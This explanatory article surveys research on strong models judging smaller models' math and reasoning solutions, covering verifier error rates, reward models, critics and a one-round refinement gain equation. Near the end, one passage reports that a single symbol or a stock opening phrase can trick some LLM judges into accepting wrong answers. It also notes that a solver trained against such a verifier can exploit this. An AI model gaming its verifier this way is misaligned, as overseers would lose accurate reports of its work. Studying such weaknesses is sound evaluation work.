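# Strong models as verifiers of smaller models' solutions, and the ceiling on gains from refinement

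## Solving, checking and revising: the background

Verifier-guided refinement is a method for improving a language model's answers. One model solves a problem, a separate verifier judges whether the solution is correct, and a model rewrites the solutions that failed. The method has mostly been studied on mathematics and multiple-choice questions, where researchers can use an answer key to check whether the rewriting helped. Much of the interest is in small models, which are cheap to run but make many mistakes. A large model might raise their accuracy considerably just by checking their work.

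The *solver* is the smaller model that writes the first solution. The *verifier* judges whether that solution is correct, and can be another language model, a classifier trained for the job, or the answer key. If the verifier judges a solution incorrect, it *flags* the solution, which then goes to the *refiner*, the model that rewrites it. A solution that is not flagged becomes the final answer.

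In *Small Language Models Need Strong Verifiers to Self-Correct Reasoning*, Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues (2024) separated checking from rewriting and stopped after one round of revision. Earlier work on small models had trained a single model to do both in one step, which made it hard to tell which skill was missing. Separating the two lets an experimenter change the verifier, keep the refiner fixed and measure the effect on final accuracy.

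### One problem from start to finish

Betty wants a wallet that costs $100 and has half the money. Her parents give her $15 and her grandparents give her twice as much as her parents. How much more does she need?

Suppose the solver adds the gifts, $15 and $30, subtracts the $45 from $100 and answers $55. It has left out the $50 that Betty already had. The verifier reads the question and the solution, answers "incorrect" and gives the reason. This flags the solution, so the refiner receives it along with the question. The refiner writes a short critique that points to the first wrong step, then a new solution that adds $50, $15 and $30 to get $95, which leaves Betty $5 short. The final answer, $5, matches the answer key.

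This example is drawn from the prompts that Zhang and colleagues wrote to show their models what to do, so it runs more smoothly than real cases. The verifier might have missed the error and left the wrong answer of $55 unchanged, or the refiner might have made a new mistake. The verifier might also have flagged a correct solution, which the refiner could then have made wrong.

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) gives a good and a bad example of GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model of the time, reviewing its own work. In the first problem, Christina has invited 16 friends and needs 0.75 gift bags per invited guest, because a quarter of guests stay away. Each bag costs $2. GPT-3.5 initially took off the quarter twice and answered $18, then corrected this to $24 on review. In the second, Terry eats two yogurts a day for 30 days, and four yogurts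 cost $5. GPT-3.5 correctly answered $75. When asked to find problems with that answer, it apologised for it and changed it to $37.50, after multiplying the daily cost of $2.50 by the 15 packs Terry needs instead of by the 30 days.

There are two common ways to get a general model to do one of these jobs. A *few-shot prompt* places a few worked examples before the new case, and the model continues the pattern without any change to its parameters. Zhang and colleagues gave their solvers eight examples for mathematics and gave GPT-4, their strong verifier, four. *Fine-tuning* changes the parameters by training the model further on examples of one task. Zhang and colleagues' best refiner was a small model fine-tuned on critiques and corrections it had produced earlier.

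### Answer keys and benchmarks

A *gold label* marks a solution as correct or incorrect according to the dataset's answer key, usually based only on the final answer. In a typical problem, reprinted in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many clips in May, and the question is how many she sold altogether. The answer is 72, so any solution that ends in 72 is labeled correct, regardless of its reasoning. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) point out in *DeepSeekMath-V2* that a model can reach the right answer through flawed logic or errors that happen to cancel out. The label is still a workable standard for short word problems, and nearly all the figures below are based on it.

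The problem about Natalia's clips comes from GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 grade-school word problems. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) released the set along with the first verifiers trained for it. The test set has 1,319 problems, and the standard solutions take two to eight calculations. CommonsenseQA asks multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, each with five options, several of which often look plausible. One question asks what a thrust with a sharp sword would result in, and the options include an injury, small cuts and a puncture wound. MATH is harder. A sample problem asks for the remainder when (n+2)(n+4)(n+6) is divided by 7, given that n leaves remainder 2 when divided by 7. Zhang and colleagues used only 181 of the easiest problems in MATH.

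### Who supplies the verdict

In *intrinsic self-correction*, the model that wrote the solution also decides whether to change it, using only what it already knows. In *extrinsic correction*, some of the information comes from outside the model, such as from a person, another model, a calculator, a search engine or an answer key. Huang and colleagues note that programming has an unusually good source of outside information, because when unit tests specify what a program should do, running the program against them shows whether it is correct, and the error messages help with fixing it.

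Extrinsic set-ups differ a lot in how much information the refiner gets from the verifier. When GPT-4 checks a small model's solution in the design of Zhang and colleagues, the refiner receives only the decision to revise. The small model has to write its own critique without seeing GPT-4's explanation of the error, so the design is a fairly clean test of how much the verdict alone helps.

### How judging came under suspicion

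In 2023 several papers reported that language models could improve their answers by criticising them. Huang and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, re-examined these results and found that some of the gains had other causes. Some procedures used gold labels to decide when to stop revising, so they required the correct answers to be known already. In another case, the task was to write text using every word on a list, but the original prompt did not clearly ask for all of them. With that prompt, revision raised coverage of the list from 44.0% to 67.0%. With a clearer prompt, the first attempt reached 81.8%, and revision lowered coverage to 75.1%.

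The models then decided for themselves what to revise. Each model answered a question, reviewed its answer and used the review to answer again, for up to two rounds.

| Model | Benchmark | First answer (%) | After one round (%) | After two rounds (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | GSM8K | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-4 | GSM8K | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | GSM8K | 91.5 | 88.0 | 90.0 |
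| Llama 2 (70B) | GSM8K | 62.0 | 43.5 | 36.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | CommonsenseQA | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4 | CommonsenseQA | 82.0 | 79.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | CommonsenseQA | 84.0 | 81.5 | 83.0 |
| Llama 2 (70B) | CommonsenseQA | 64.0 | 37.5 | 36.5 |

Every model scored lower at the end than at the start. Some of the drops are small. All models except GPT-3.5 answered 200 sampled questions per benchmark, so GPT-4's four-point drop on GSM8K is a net loss of eight questions. The drops for Llama 2 (Meta's open model, here the 70-billion-parameter version) and for GPT-3.5 on CommonsenseQA are far too large for sampling to explain.

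On GSM8K, GPT-3.5 kept its first answer about three quarters of the time. When it changed its answer, it went from right to wrong more often than the reverse. Huang and colleagues concluded that the models "cannot properly judge the correctness of their reasoning". This is an inference, since the procedure didn't include a separate verdict that could be scored. The prompt for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 was also leading, because telling them to find problems implies that there are some. With three different review prompts, Llama 2's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 62.0% to 43.5%, 46.5% and 58.0% after one round, and the prompt that caused the smallest drop there caused the largest on CommonsenseQA. But none of the prompts produced a gain on either benchmark, for Llama 2 or for GPT-4-Turbo, so poor wording can't fully explain the results.

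The paper offers a second explanation, which has less to do with the model's judgement. If the first prompt was good, the first answer is already about the best the model will give, and a request for review only adds text that steers the model away from it. If poor judgement is the problem, a reliable verdict from outside should help a lot. But if the second attempt is no better than the first, a reliable verdict keeps the model from changing right answers and does little to fix wrong ones.

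### What changed after 2023

The survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024) found no work in which a model successfully corrected its own mistakes on general tasks with feedback from prompting alone. It did find successes with reliable outside feedback or after large-scale fine-tuning.

In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) trained Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash to correct its own answers. Reinforcement learning adjusts a model by rewarding some of its outputs over others, and here the reward included a bonus for turning a wrong first answer into a right second one and a penalty for the opposite. Before training, revision lowered the model's accuracy on MATH from 52.6% to 41.4%. After training, it raised accuracy from 60.0% to 64.4%. Most of the improvement came from spoiling fewer right answers, which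 fell from 15.8% of all problems to 1.4%, while the share of problems where revision fixed a wrong answer rose only from 4.6% to 5.8%. This fits the diagnosis of poor judgement quite well, although a model can also learn to avoid damage by editing less.

Later work trained models directly to judge proofs. Shao and colleagues at DeepSeek noticed that their proof-writing model tended to rate its own proofs as correct even when a separate verifier easily found flaws, though it could repair a proof once it had the verifier's comments. They then rewarded the model for assessing itself accurately as well as for writing good proofs, and it improved its proofs over up to seven successive revisions. The team's own verifier scored the proofs in that test. Human experts also graded the system's best proofs from a much larger search, and gave it 118 out of 120 points on the 2024 Putnam competition for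 undergraduates.

Becoming a better solver mostly does not make a model a better judge, according to *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained three small Qwen models either to solve mathematics problems or to judge their own solutions, then had each model judge solutions from a different model. For the smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, training in solving barely changed accuracy at judging (45.6% before, 46.0% after), while training in judging raised it to 62.3%. The two kinds of training had nearly the same effect on the model with 7 billion parameters, raising its accuracy at judging from 64.5% to 68.8% and 69.5% respectively. The evidence that models can get better at solving without getting better at judging is therefore stronger for very small models. Perhaps more surprisingly, training in judging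 also made the models about as good at solving as training in solving did.

Newer models sometimes gain from revision without any special training. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tested five of them and saw the largest gains on SAT, the task of finding true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula, where solutions are hard to find but easy to check. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, rose from 75.6% to 93.6% on SAT but fell from 35.0% to 34.5% on a set of difficult multiple-choice reasoning questions. No model changed more than 2.1% of its answers from right to wrong on SAT, compared with as many as 13.25% on the reasoning benchmarks. Self-correction therefore seems to work best where answers are easy to judge, which again fits the 2023 diagnosis.

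Open models can still lose accuracy when they revise their own answers. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, found that a second pass lowered accuracy on GSM8K in 10 of 28 settings. The exact count may be unreliable because some of the starting accuracies are implausibly low (17.4% for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters), and the paper warns that answer extraction and length limits can distort the measurements. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, reports that almost every new system that criticizes its own work now ties that criticism to an outside signal, such as a program's output or a formal solver, rather than relying on self-criticism alone.

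A good outside verdict might help a model substantially. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) cites evidence that models that fail to locate an error in a chain of reasoning can often correct it once told where it is. The evidence for small models is less encouraging. In *More Yap Less Meaning*, Igitkhanian and Arakelyan (2026) showed models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters the correct answers to problems they had got wrong, then had them write hints for themselves that did not give the answers away. With these hints, the models gained only 4.4 percentage points on average.

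If judging is the weak step, a better verifier should help. To find out how much, Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4 as the verifier, and then the answer key, while the small model still did the revising.

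## Prompting a strong model to judge solutions, and what decides its accuracy

Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4 as an *off-the-shelf verifier*, a general model prompted to judge solutions without special training for the task.

### The verifying prompt

The paper prints two of the prompt's four examples, both about Betty's wallet. The first shows the solution that leaves out Betty's own $50 and ends at $55, followed by an instruction to answer "correct" or "incorrect" and explain the reasoning. The sample reply calls the solution incorrect and points out the missing $50. The second example repeats the wallet question with a solution that reaches $5, and its sample reply calls that solution correct and briefly adds up the money.

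The two examples share a question and differ only in the solution, so the model cannot infer the verdict from the question alone. They give less guidance on how to check a solution, because the sample replies do not go through it step by step, and the first reply misses an error. The solution's second step wrongly says that the parents' $15 is half of the remaining amount, and the paper's separate prompt for writing critiques treats that step as the first error. Missing it does no direct harm here, because the design uses only the verdict.

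The order of the verdict and explanation in the reply probably matters more. Each word a language model writes can depend only on the text before it. GPT-4 gives its verdict before writing any reasoning about the solution, so its explanation cannot change the verdict.

A *generative verifier* instead writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. Newer measurements suggest that this helps a lot. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) tested judges on JudgeBench, where the judge picks the correct one of two responses and guessing scores 50%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 scored 84.4% when it answered directly and 93.1% when it reasoned first. Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, rose from 65.6% to 84.0%, although it took about two minutes per judgement on a laptop. Choosing between two responses is a different task from judging one, so these figures don't show how much GPT-4 would have gained. But they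 suggest that a model judges less accurately than it could when the prompt asks for the verdict first.

### Counting a verifier's mistakes

A verifier can accept a wrong solution or flag a correct one. The *detection rate* (d) is the share of wrong solutions that it flags, and the *false-alarm rate* (f) is the share of correct solutions that it flags. Many papers treat a correct solution as the positive case, so they call d the true negative rate and 1 − f the true positive rate. "False positive" means accepting a wrong solution in some papers and rejecting a correct one in others.

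GPT-4's verdicts on Llama 2's solutions to the GSM8K test set were approximately as follows:

| Llama 2's solution | GPT-4 flagged it | GPT-4 accepted it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 760 | 68 | 828 |
| Correct | 75 | 416 | 491 |

The counts in the table are a reconstruction, accurate to within a few problems. They fit three figures that Zhang and colleagues report: Llama 2 solved 37.2% of the 1,319 problems, GPT-4 flagged 63.3% of the solutions, and GPT-4's F1 score (explained below) was 88.4. They also reproduce the final accuracy in the paper.

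From the table, GPT-4's detection rate was 760 out of 828, or 92%, and its false-alarm rate was 75 out of 491, or 15%. Plain accuracy, the share of all verdicts that were right, was 89%. Plain accuracy can mislead when most solutions are wrong or most are correct. A verifier that flagged everything would score 63% on these solutions without reading any of them. *Balanced accuracy* avoids this by averaging the detection rate and the share of correct solutions accepted:

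balanced accuracy = (d + (1 − f)) / 2

Flagging everything scores 50% on this measure, as does accepting everything or tossing a coin. GPT-4 scored 88%.

*F1* combines precision and recall for one kind of verdict, and equals twice their product divided by their sum. For flags, precision is the share of flagged solutions that were wrong (760 of 835, or 91.0%) and recall is the detection rate, which gives an F1 of 91.4%. The same calculation for acceptances gives 85.3%. The paper's figure of 88.4 is the average of the two. No other reading fits the paper's numbers for Llama 2, which flagged only 3.7% of solutions when prompted to judge its own work and had an F1 of 31.9. With so few flags, F1 would be at most 12 for flags alone and at least 50 for acceptances alone.

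Llama 2 was almost useless as its own judge. The same reconstruction suggests that it caught about 40 of its 828 wrong solutions, or 5%. GPT-3.5 did better but was still far behind GPT-4. In a separate test on solutions from a fine-tuned Llama 2, GPT-3.5 had an F1 of 59.7, or 63.6 when ten judgments of each solution were combined, and GPT-4 had 89.2.

GPT-4 was weaker at judging answers to everyday knowledge questions. On CommonsenseQA, it flagged 38.8% of Llama 2's solutions as wrong when only 30.3% were, and its F1 was 80.3. These figures imply that it caught about 85% of the wrong solutions and mistakenly flagged about 19% of the correct ones. Because most of Llama 2's solutions were correct, this false-alarm rate meant that about a third of the solutions GPT-4 sent for rewriting were already right, compared with about one in eleven on GSM8K.

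### Classifiers, reward models and critics

Zhang and colleagues also trained a verifier. They took the small model that wrote the solutions, added an output that estimates the probability that a solution is wrong, and trained it on the model's own solutions, labeled from the answer key. This classifier takes little compute to run because it writes no text. It flags a solution when the estimated probability is above a threshold, which the researchers chose for the best accuracy on a separate set of problems.

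That threshold depends partly on the refiner. On GSM8K, the classifier for Llama 2 flagged 2.7% of solutions with a prompted refiner and 19.0% with a fine-tuned one, probably because flagging helped more often with the better refiner. Both rates were far below the 62.8% of solutions that were wrong. In the test on the fine-tuned Llama 2, the classifier's F1 was 47.3, lower than GPT-3.5's. The classifiers also transferred to new datasets less well than the refiners did.

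*Reward models* score solutions. An outcome reward model scores a whole solution, usually after training on examples of better and worse answers, and a process reward model scores each step. Both need a threshold to flag anything, and changing it can reduce one kind of mistake while increasing the other. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of verifier errors, cites a reward model that accepted 2.0% of wrong solutions but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. A language model that judged solutions to MATH problems accepted 33.6% of the wrong ones and rejected 16.2% of the correct ones. The two tests used different solutions, so the results don't show which verifier is better. The wrong solutions given to the reward model were also made by corrupting other solutions, which may have made them easier to spot.

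A fairer comparison measures how many errors each verifier catches at the same false-alarm rate. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) did this for mathematical proofs. It also tested a *critic*, a verifier that looks for specific errors. The system splits a proof into smaller and smaller parts and prompts a model to propose possible errors in each. A second step checks each proposed error separately to decide whether it is real and serious enough to invalidate the proof. The system flags the proof if any error passes this check.

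The table shows detection rates when each method could flag at most 5% of correct proofs. Putnam100 is at university competition level, and FirstProof-Eval is at research level.

| Model | Method | Putnam100 (%) | FirstProof-Eval (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | One judgement | 0 | 0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Vote over repeated judgements | 38.4 | 35.9 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Propose errors, then check each | 70.4 | 58.0 |
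| gpt-oss-120b | The same, with a trained checker | 89.6 | 62.3 |
| GPT-5 mini | One judgement | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5 mini | Vote over repeated judgements | 58.1 | 42.6 |
| GPT-5 mini | Propose errors, then check each | 82.9 | 60.0 |

A zero means the method raised too many false alarms to stay within the limit, so the only permitted policy was to accept every proof. A single yes-or-no judgement has no threshold to adjust, whereas with voting, the number of votes needed to flag a proof can be raised or lowered. The test used the thresholds that worked best on these same proofs, so a user who had to choose them in advance would probably do somewhat worse.

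The critic seems to have an advantage because it answers a narrower question. Nie and colleagues tested gpt-oss-120b on FirstProof-Eval, measuring how reliably its scores separated bad cases from good ones on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The model got 0.68 when it judged whole proofs and 0.90 when it judged single proposed errors. The complete system still misses many flawed proofs because it must also find the errors, which the second figure doesn't measure.

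### Hard problems and plausible mistakes

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, examined what makes a prompted verifier accurate. They used 15 models (14 open ones with 2 to 72 billion parameters, and GPT-4o) both as solvers and as verifiers. Twelve benchmarks supplied 2,347 problems in mathematics, 1,196 on academic knowledge and 901 in reasoning about short texts. Each model attempted every problem 64 times, and the researchers measured a problem's difficulty by the average success rate across all the models. The verifiers then judged eight attempts by each solver at each problem, half of them correct where possible. They had no answer key and explained their reasoning before giving a verdict.

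The verifiers rejected more correct solutions on harder problems, across model families and in all three subject areas. Difficulty had no consistent effect on the detection rate.

Zhou and colleagues explain this by noting that verifiers often solve the problem themselves and compare answers. In one example, Alice and Bob each have a bag with one ball in each of the same five colors. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, then Bob moves a random ball back. The problem asks for the probability that the two bags end up with the same contents. Bob's bag holds six balls when he draws, and two of them share a color, so the probability is 2/6, or 1/3. A small Qwen model answered correctly. GPT-4o, acting as verifier, incorrectly required Bob to return one particular ball, calculated a probability of 1/5, and rejected the correct solution.

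To see how common this is, the researchers had GPT-4.1 mini read a large sample of GPT-4o's judgements. On hard problems, it found a mistake in GPT-4o's own attempt to solve the problem in 39.1% of the false alarms. The rest had some other cause, or one that GPT-4.1 mini didn't detect.

Some false alarms depend on how strictly one reads the question. In one problem, the text states that platypuses are mammals, and the question is whether it follows that they are reptiles. The answer key gives "uncertain", because nothing in the text rules out an animal being both. The verifier, Qwen2.5-72B, judged the answer to be "no", as many people would, and rejected a solution that matched the key.

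A simple model shows why difficulty would affect false alarms much more than detection. Suppose a verifier does nothing except solve the problem and compare answers. Let s be the chance that it solves the problem correctly, and let m be the chance that, when it and the solver are both wrong, they give the same wrong answer. Then:

f = 1 − s

d = 1 − (1 − s)m

The verifier rejects a correct solution whenever its own answer is wrong. It accepts a wrong solution only if it reaches the same wrong answer. Suppose m, the chance that a wrong answer from the verifier matches the wrong solution's answer, is 0.1. If s, the verifier's own accuracy, falls from 0.9 to 0.5, the false-alarm rate rises from 10% to 50%, while the detection rate falls only from 99% to 95%.

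Multiple-choice questions are different because they offer few wrong answers. With three options and a verifier that always gets the problem wrong, m is about one half. The verifier then rejects every correct solution but only half of the wrong ones, for a balanced accuracy of 25%. Zhou and colleagues saw balanced accuracy below 50% on the hardest text-reasoning problems and explain it this way.

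The prompt used by Zhang and colleagues also seems to have left some of GPT-4's ability unused. In tests by Huang and colleagues, GPT-4 solved 95.5% of GSM8K problems when it wrote out its work. If it had judged solutions by solving each problem and comparing answers, it would therefore have raised false alarms on about 5% of correct solutions, or fewer, since Llama 2 tended to succeed on the easier problems. The actual rate was about 15%. On CommonsenseQA, where GPT-4 answered 82.0% of questions correctly, the same method would give a rate of about 18%, close to the actual 19%. The order of the reply may matter mainly for problems that take several steps of calculation, which would explain the difference between the benchmarks, although the two papers may have used different versions of GPT-4.

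The second major finding of Zhou and colleagues is that better solvers make mistakes that are harder to catch. On mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B flagged 68% of the wrong solutions by Llama 3.1 8B, but only 17% of those by Qwen3-32B. The comparison used only problems that every solver had got wrong at least once, so the gap isn't simply due to the stronger solver failing on harder problems.

The verifier probably accepts many wrong solutions because they are well written. If it were instead solving each problem itself and comparing answers, that wouldn't easily explain a detection rate of 17%, because it would have to be wrong on at least 83% of the problems, and nearly always in the same way as the solver. Weak solvers' solutions often contain obvious signs of error, such as arithmetic slips, contradictions or a missing final answer, and these became rarer as the solvers improved. One problem was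 to find the probability of an even sum when two people each pick one of the first six primes at random. The Llama model wrote that 2 plus an odd prime gives an odd sum, but later counted those cases as even and concluded that the probability was 1. Qwen2.5-72B rejected that solution. A strong solver is more likely to overlook a case early on and then reason consistently to a wrong answer.

Errors in the answer key may exaggerate the drop somewhat. When the key is wrong, a strong solver's correct answer counts as a mistake, and a verifier that accepts it appears to have missed an error. The researchers used several programs and two models to avoid counting correct answers as wrong because of unusual formatting, but this would not fix errors in the key.

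Models that solved more problems were also better verifiers overall, but the improvement was modest even on problems of medium difficulty, where the relationship was steadiest. On mathematics problems that the models solved 40% to 50% of the time on average, Qwen3-32B solved about 80% and had a balanced accuracy of about 75%, while a model that solved about 50% reached about 70%. On harder problems, with average success rates of 20% to 30%, Qwen3-32B solved about 60% and Qwen2.5-72B about 40%, yet both had a balanced accuracy of around 70%. Nearly all the verifiers could solve the easiest problems, but some still judged solutions better than others, with a gap of about 10 points between Qwen3-32B and the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B.

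The findings on difficulty and solver strength held for two other verifying prompts, one of which told the verifier to solve the problem first, and for a model with 235 billion parameters. They also held for models that reason at length, except that these models caught more errors on easier problems as well as raising fewer false alarms. Conditions are therefore good for verifying a small model's solutions to grade-school problems, because the problems are easy for the verifier and the mistakes are often obvious. GPT-4's detection rate of 92% on Llama 2's solutions should not be expected on a stronger solver's work.

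### Judging a relative's work

If verifiers tend to accept mistakes they would make themselves, a verifier unlike the solver should do better. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) tested this on nine benchmarks with 37 open models from seven families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They compared *self-verification*, where a model judges its own solutions, with judging solutions from other models in the same family and from models in other families. They count the original and further-trained versions of a model line as separate families, so some "cross-family" pairs are closely related.

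Their main measure is *verifier gain*, the share of accepted solutions that are correct minus the solver's accuracy. It estimates how much accuracy would rise if the solver kept producing new solutions until the verifier accepted one. This resampling differs from refinement but uses the same verdicts.

Verifier gain was largest when models judged solutions from other families and smallest when they judged their own. Better solvers were more likely than weaker ones to accept wrong solutions from themselves or their own family, but slightly less likely to accept wrong solutions from other families. The researchers also measured how similar the models' solutions were, for 24 pairs within families and 108 across families. The more similar the solutions, the more often the verifier accepted wrong answers. Across families, verifier gain also fell as similarity rose, but within families the two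 had no clear relationship.

In the simple model above, similar models have a higher m. They are more likely to give the same wrong answer, so the detection rate falls.

However, the comparison does not hold the solver's strength constant. A strong model judging itself faces a strong solver's mistakes, which are the hardest to catch, while many of the solvers it judges from other families are weaker. A strong solver also leaves less room for improvement, since a model that is already right 90% of the time can gain at most 10 points. These two effects could produce much of the difference between self-verification and cross-family verification even if family made no difference. The results on similarity are better evidence for a family effect, although similarity may correlate with strength.

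Lu and colleagues suggest that strong models gain little from judging themselves partly because they already check their work while solving. Phrases such as "wait" and "let me check" appeared in 96% of solutions by Qwen3 models and 73% of those by DeepSeek's, compared with 1–2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. Counting phrases is a crude measure, since "wait" doesn't always introduce a check, but the difference is large. Further training in reasoning raised the Qwen3 models' accuracy as solvers by 35.4 percentage points and made them better judges of other model families' solutions, but they accepted more of their own wrong answers.

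Mathematics and logic puzzles also gave larger gains than questions about facts. A completed Sudoku grid is much easier to check than to fill in, but checking who won a battle requires the same knowledge as answering the question. This is consistent with GPT-4's results, which were weaker on CommonsenseQA than on GSM8K. The solvers GPT-4 judged there, Llama 2 and Gemma, were much weaker models from other companies, a pairing that was also the most favorable in this study.

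### Frontier models as graders in 2026

Newer models are much better at mathematics than GPT-4 was, and researchers now test them on much harder judging tasks. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and four smaller open models as verifiers of proofs for Olympiad-level problems. Human experts had graded the proofs, and a proof counted as correct only if it had received full marks. The verifiers had no reference solution or marking scheme.

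Average balanced accuracy ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The smaller models scored lower mainly because they accepted flawed proofs more often than the frontier models did, by 13.3 percentage points on average. False-alarm rates differed by only 1.1 points. Sometimes a small model repeated the flawed argument and approved it, and sometimes it supplied a missing step itself and then treated the proof as complete.

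The wording of the prompt could matter more than the choice of model. One of the three prompts demanded a strict step-by-step check, and it lowered GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy by 27.3 points because the model started to reject correct proofs. That drop is larger than the gap between the best and worst models. Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-4 four examples, and other examples might therefore have given quite different error rates.

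Naik and colleagues also used prompts to improve the smaller models. They had an AI coding agent write prompts to check for particular problems, such as false lemmas or conclusions that don't follow. One uses the models' habit of filling in gaps by asking the model to repair the proof, and treats the need for a repair as a sign that the proof is wrong. With the strictest single prompt, gpt-oss-120b identified 108 of 140 known errors, and 12 prompts together caught nearly all of them. But some of these prompts, used alone, flagged more than a third of correct proofs. The final method makes 12 calls with a mixture of general and specialized prompts and accepts a proof if at least eight approve. On one of the three datasets, this raised Qwen3.5-35B from 75.5% to 85.2%, higher than both frontier models scored with a single prompt.

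By November 2026, the best judges scored close to the maximum on some older tests. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 94.7% on JudgeBench in Subramanian's experiments. Other tasks remain difficult even for newer models. *VerifierBench* (2026) tested 19 models on writing programs that check whether an AI agent has completed a task. GPT-6 Astra did best overall, but every model was worse at accepting valid solutions (21.1% to 70.2% accepted) than at rejecting invalid ones (79.2% to 96.3% rejected). In a refinement system, verifiers like these would send much valid work back for rewriting. The small proof-checkers were too lenient instead, so language models are not consistently too lenient or too strict.

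Some judges are also easy to fool. *Checking the Checkers* cites tests in which a single symbol or a standard opening phrase was enough to get an answer accepted. Such tricks raised Llama 3 70B's average rate of accepting wrong answers to 80.6%, compared with 14.6% for GPT-4o and 6.0% for OpenAI's o1. This is mainly a danger when a solver trains against the verifier, because a solver that writes one solution without feedback from earlier verdicts can't learn what the verifier rewards.

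### Reference answers and calculators

If many false alarms come from the verifier's own failed attempts at the problem, giving it the answer should remove them. Providing the answer does help a lot on questions with one correct answer. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) tested a judge on 500 pairs of answers to factual questions. The judge's balanced accuracy was 64.5% with no help, 85.2% when it could read the relevant background text, and 91.9% when it had the reference answer instead.

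A strong model can write the reference in place of an answer key. Subramanian had GPT-5.6 write one for each JudgeBench problem and gave these references to 14 fast judging models, which return a verdict without writing out their reasoning. Eleven of them reached 90.3% to 93.4% accuracy, about the same as GPT-5.6 when it reasoned first. The weakest rose from 66.6% to 88.0%. The strong model has to solve the problem to write the reference, so this saves money mainly when many candidate solutions share one reference.

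References can make a judge less accurate when several answers would be acceptable. On a benchmark where the judge chooses the best of four responses to more varied requests, adding a reference lowered the best fast model's score from 87.0% to 81.8%. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* tested whether a judge could tell if sentences were faithful to an article. Balanced accuracy was 76.9% with the article alone but fell to about 62% with a reference added, because the judge started to reject true sentences that the reference didn't mention. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) covers the opposite failure, in which judges told to follow the reference make mistakes because of their own knowledge.

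According to *T1*, small verifiers struggle with the more basic tasks of calculation and fact-checking, even after training on the judgements of larger models. *T1* proposes using a tool such as a code interpreter to remove solutions that fail its checks, then having the small model judge the rest. With this method, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model choosing among several of its own attempts outperformed an 8-billion-parameter one on MATH.

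Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentV-RL*, gave a 4-billion-parameter verifier access to Python and trained it to decide when to run code. The verifier checks a solution forwards, from the facts in the problem to the conclusion, and backwards, from the answer to the problem's conditions. They tested it by having it choose the best of 128 solutions to each problem. The table gives the accuracy of the chosen solutions.

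| Verifier | GSM8K (%) | MATH500 (%) | AIME 2024 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, prompted | 83.9 | 51.0 | 33.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, prompted, reasons first | 92.2 | 72.4 | 36.7 |
| Outcome reward model, 70B | 91.5 | 55.4 | 40.0 |
| Process reward model, 7B | 95.4 | 70.2 | 46.7 |
| Qwen3-4B, trained, with Python | 93.3 | 79.0 | 53.3 |

Training and Python together added only about one point on GSM8K over prompting the same 4-billion-parameter model. On AIME, a difficult competition for high-school students, they added almost 17 points, or just five of the 30 problems. The table does not separate the effect of Python from that of training. The table also shows that size is a poor guide to a verifier's quality, since the 70-billion-parameter reward model scored below a process reward model a tenth of its size on all three benchmarks.

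## How verifier errors turn into gains or losses in one round

A false alarm can lead the refiner to change a correct answer to a wrong one, while a missed error only leaves a wrong answer in place. The total effect on accuracy also depends on how good the refiner is and how many of the solver's answers were correct to begin with.

### The one-round equation

The solver's *initial accuracy* (a) is the share of problems it gets right before any refinement. The *fix rate* (g) is the share of flagged wrong solutions that the refiner turns into correct ones, and the *break rate* (b) is the share of flagged correct solutions that it turns into wrong ones. With the detection rate d and the false-alarm rate f, the change in accuracy after one round is:

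gain = (1 − a)·d·g − a·f·b

The term (1 − a)·d·g measures repairs, the share of all solutions that start out wrong and that the verifier flags and the refiner fixes. The term a·f·b measures damage, the share that start out correct and that the verifier flags and the refiner breaks. Nothing else changes the score. Accepted solutions stay as they are, and replacing one wrong answer with another makes no difference.

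Suppose two solvers each attempt 1,000 problems, one with 40% initial accuracy and the other with 90%. In both cases, the verifier flags 90% of wrong solutions and 10% of correct ones, and the refiner fixes 15% of the flagged wrong solutions and breaks 60% of the flagged correct ones. These rates are invented, but the refiner's are plausible for a weak model, which will often fail again on a problem that was too hard the first time and will often change a correct solution that the verifier flags.

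| | Solver at 40% | Solver at 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong at the start | 600 | 100 |
| Wrong and flagged | 540 | 90 |
| Fixed | 81 | 13.5 |
| Correct at the start | 400 | 900 |
| Correct and flagged | 40 | 90 |
| Broken | 24 | 54 |
| Net change | +57 | −40.5 |
| Final accuracy | 45.7% | 86.0% |

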